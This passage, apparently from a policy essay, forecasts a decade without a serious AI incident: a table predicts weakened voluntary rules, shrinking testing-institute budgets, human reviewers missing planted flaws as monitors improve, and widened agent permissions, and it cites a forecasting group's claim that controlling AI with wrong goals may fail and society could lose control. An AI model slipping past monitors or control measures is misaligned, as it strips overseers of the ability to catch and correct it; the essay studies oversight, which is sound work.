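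Resilience also depends on having time to recover. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that there will be time in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that controlling AI systems would be enough even if their goals were wrong. If it is right, a society could recover well from ordinary cyberattacks and still lose control of AI.

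### Predictions for a quiet decade

The predictions below are for a decade without an AI incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The record supports the first five, and the sixth follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies weaken voluntary rules before legislatures repeal reporting laws | Companies drop rules like OpenAI's 30-minute limit without tests showing less need for them | The rules survive, or the laws go first |
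| Governments keep their testing institutes but spend less on them | The British institute has £35–46 million a year in today's money, down from about £66 million | Its budget keeps up with inflation, or the institute closes |
| Human reviewers get worse as monitors improve | Reviewers catch a falling share of the planted flaws that monitors miss | They catch as many equally difficult flaws as before |
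| Companies widen agents' permissions mainly because nothing has gone wrong | Safety reports cite years of uneventful use | Safety reports cite new tests of the wider permissions |
| Companies that report many small failures stay more careful | They keep more of their safeguards than companies that report few | The two groups weaken their safeguards equally |
| If AI is a normal technology, the danger stays manageable as systems improve | Outside investigators search hard and find fewer serious failures | They find serious failures that companies missed or hid |

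The prediction about voluntary rules is the safest, since Anthropic gave up its pause commitment even without a quiet period. The British budget range is much more doubtful because it assumes that the institute's money will lose value at the same rate as one of the two American preparedness grants. Those programmes covered a different country and a different danger.

Better monitors could make human reviewers look worse than they are, because the flaws that still get past the monitors would be harder to spot. Companies would need to keep a fixed set of planted flaws and show reviewers some without running the monitor first. Comparing companies by how much they report has a similar problem, since careful companies probably report more to begin with. It would be better to compare how each company's safeguards change after a law makes it start reporting.

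If outside investigators search hard for ten years and find little, some of the weakening in the other rows would be justified relaxation rather than complacency. The search would require money and access to the companies' systems, and both would be harder to get with each quiet year. Governments that want to know in 2036 whether relaxation was justified should secure both now.
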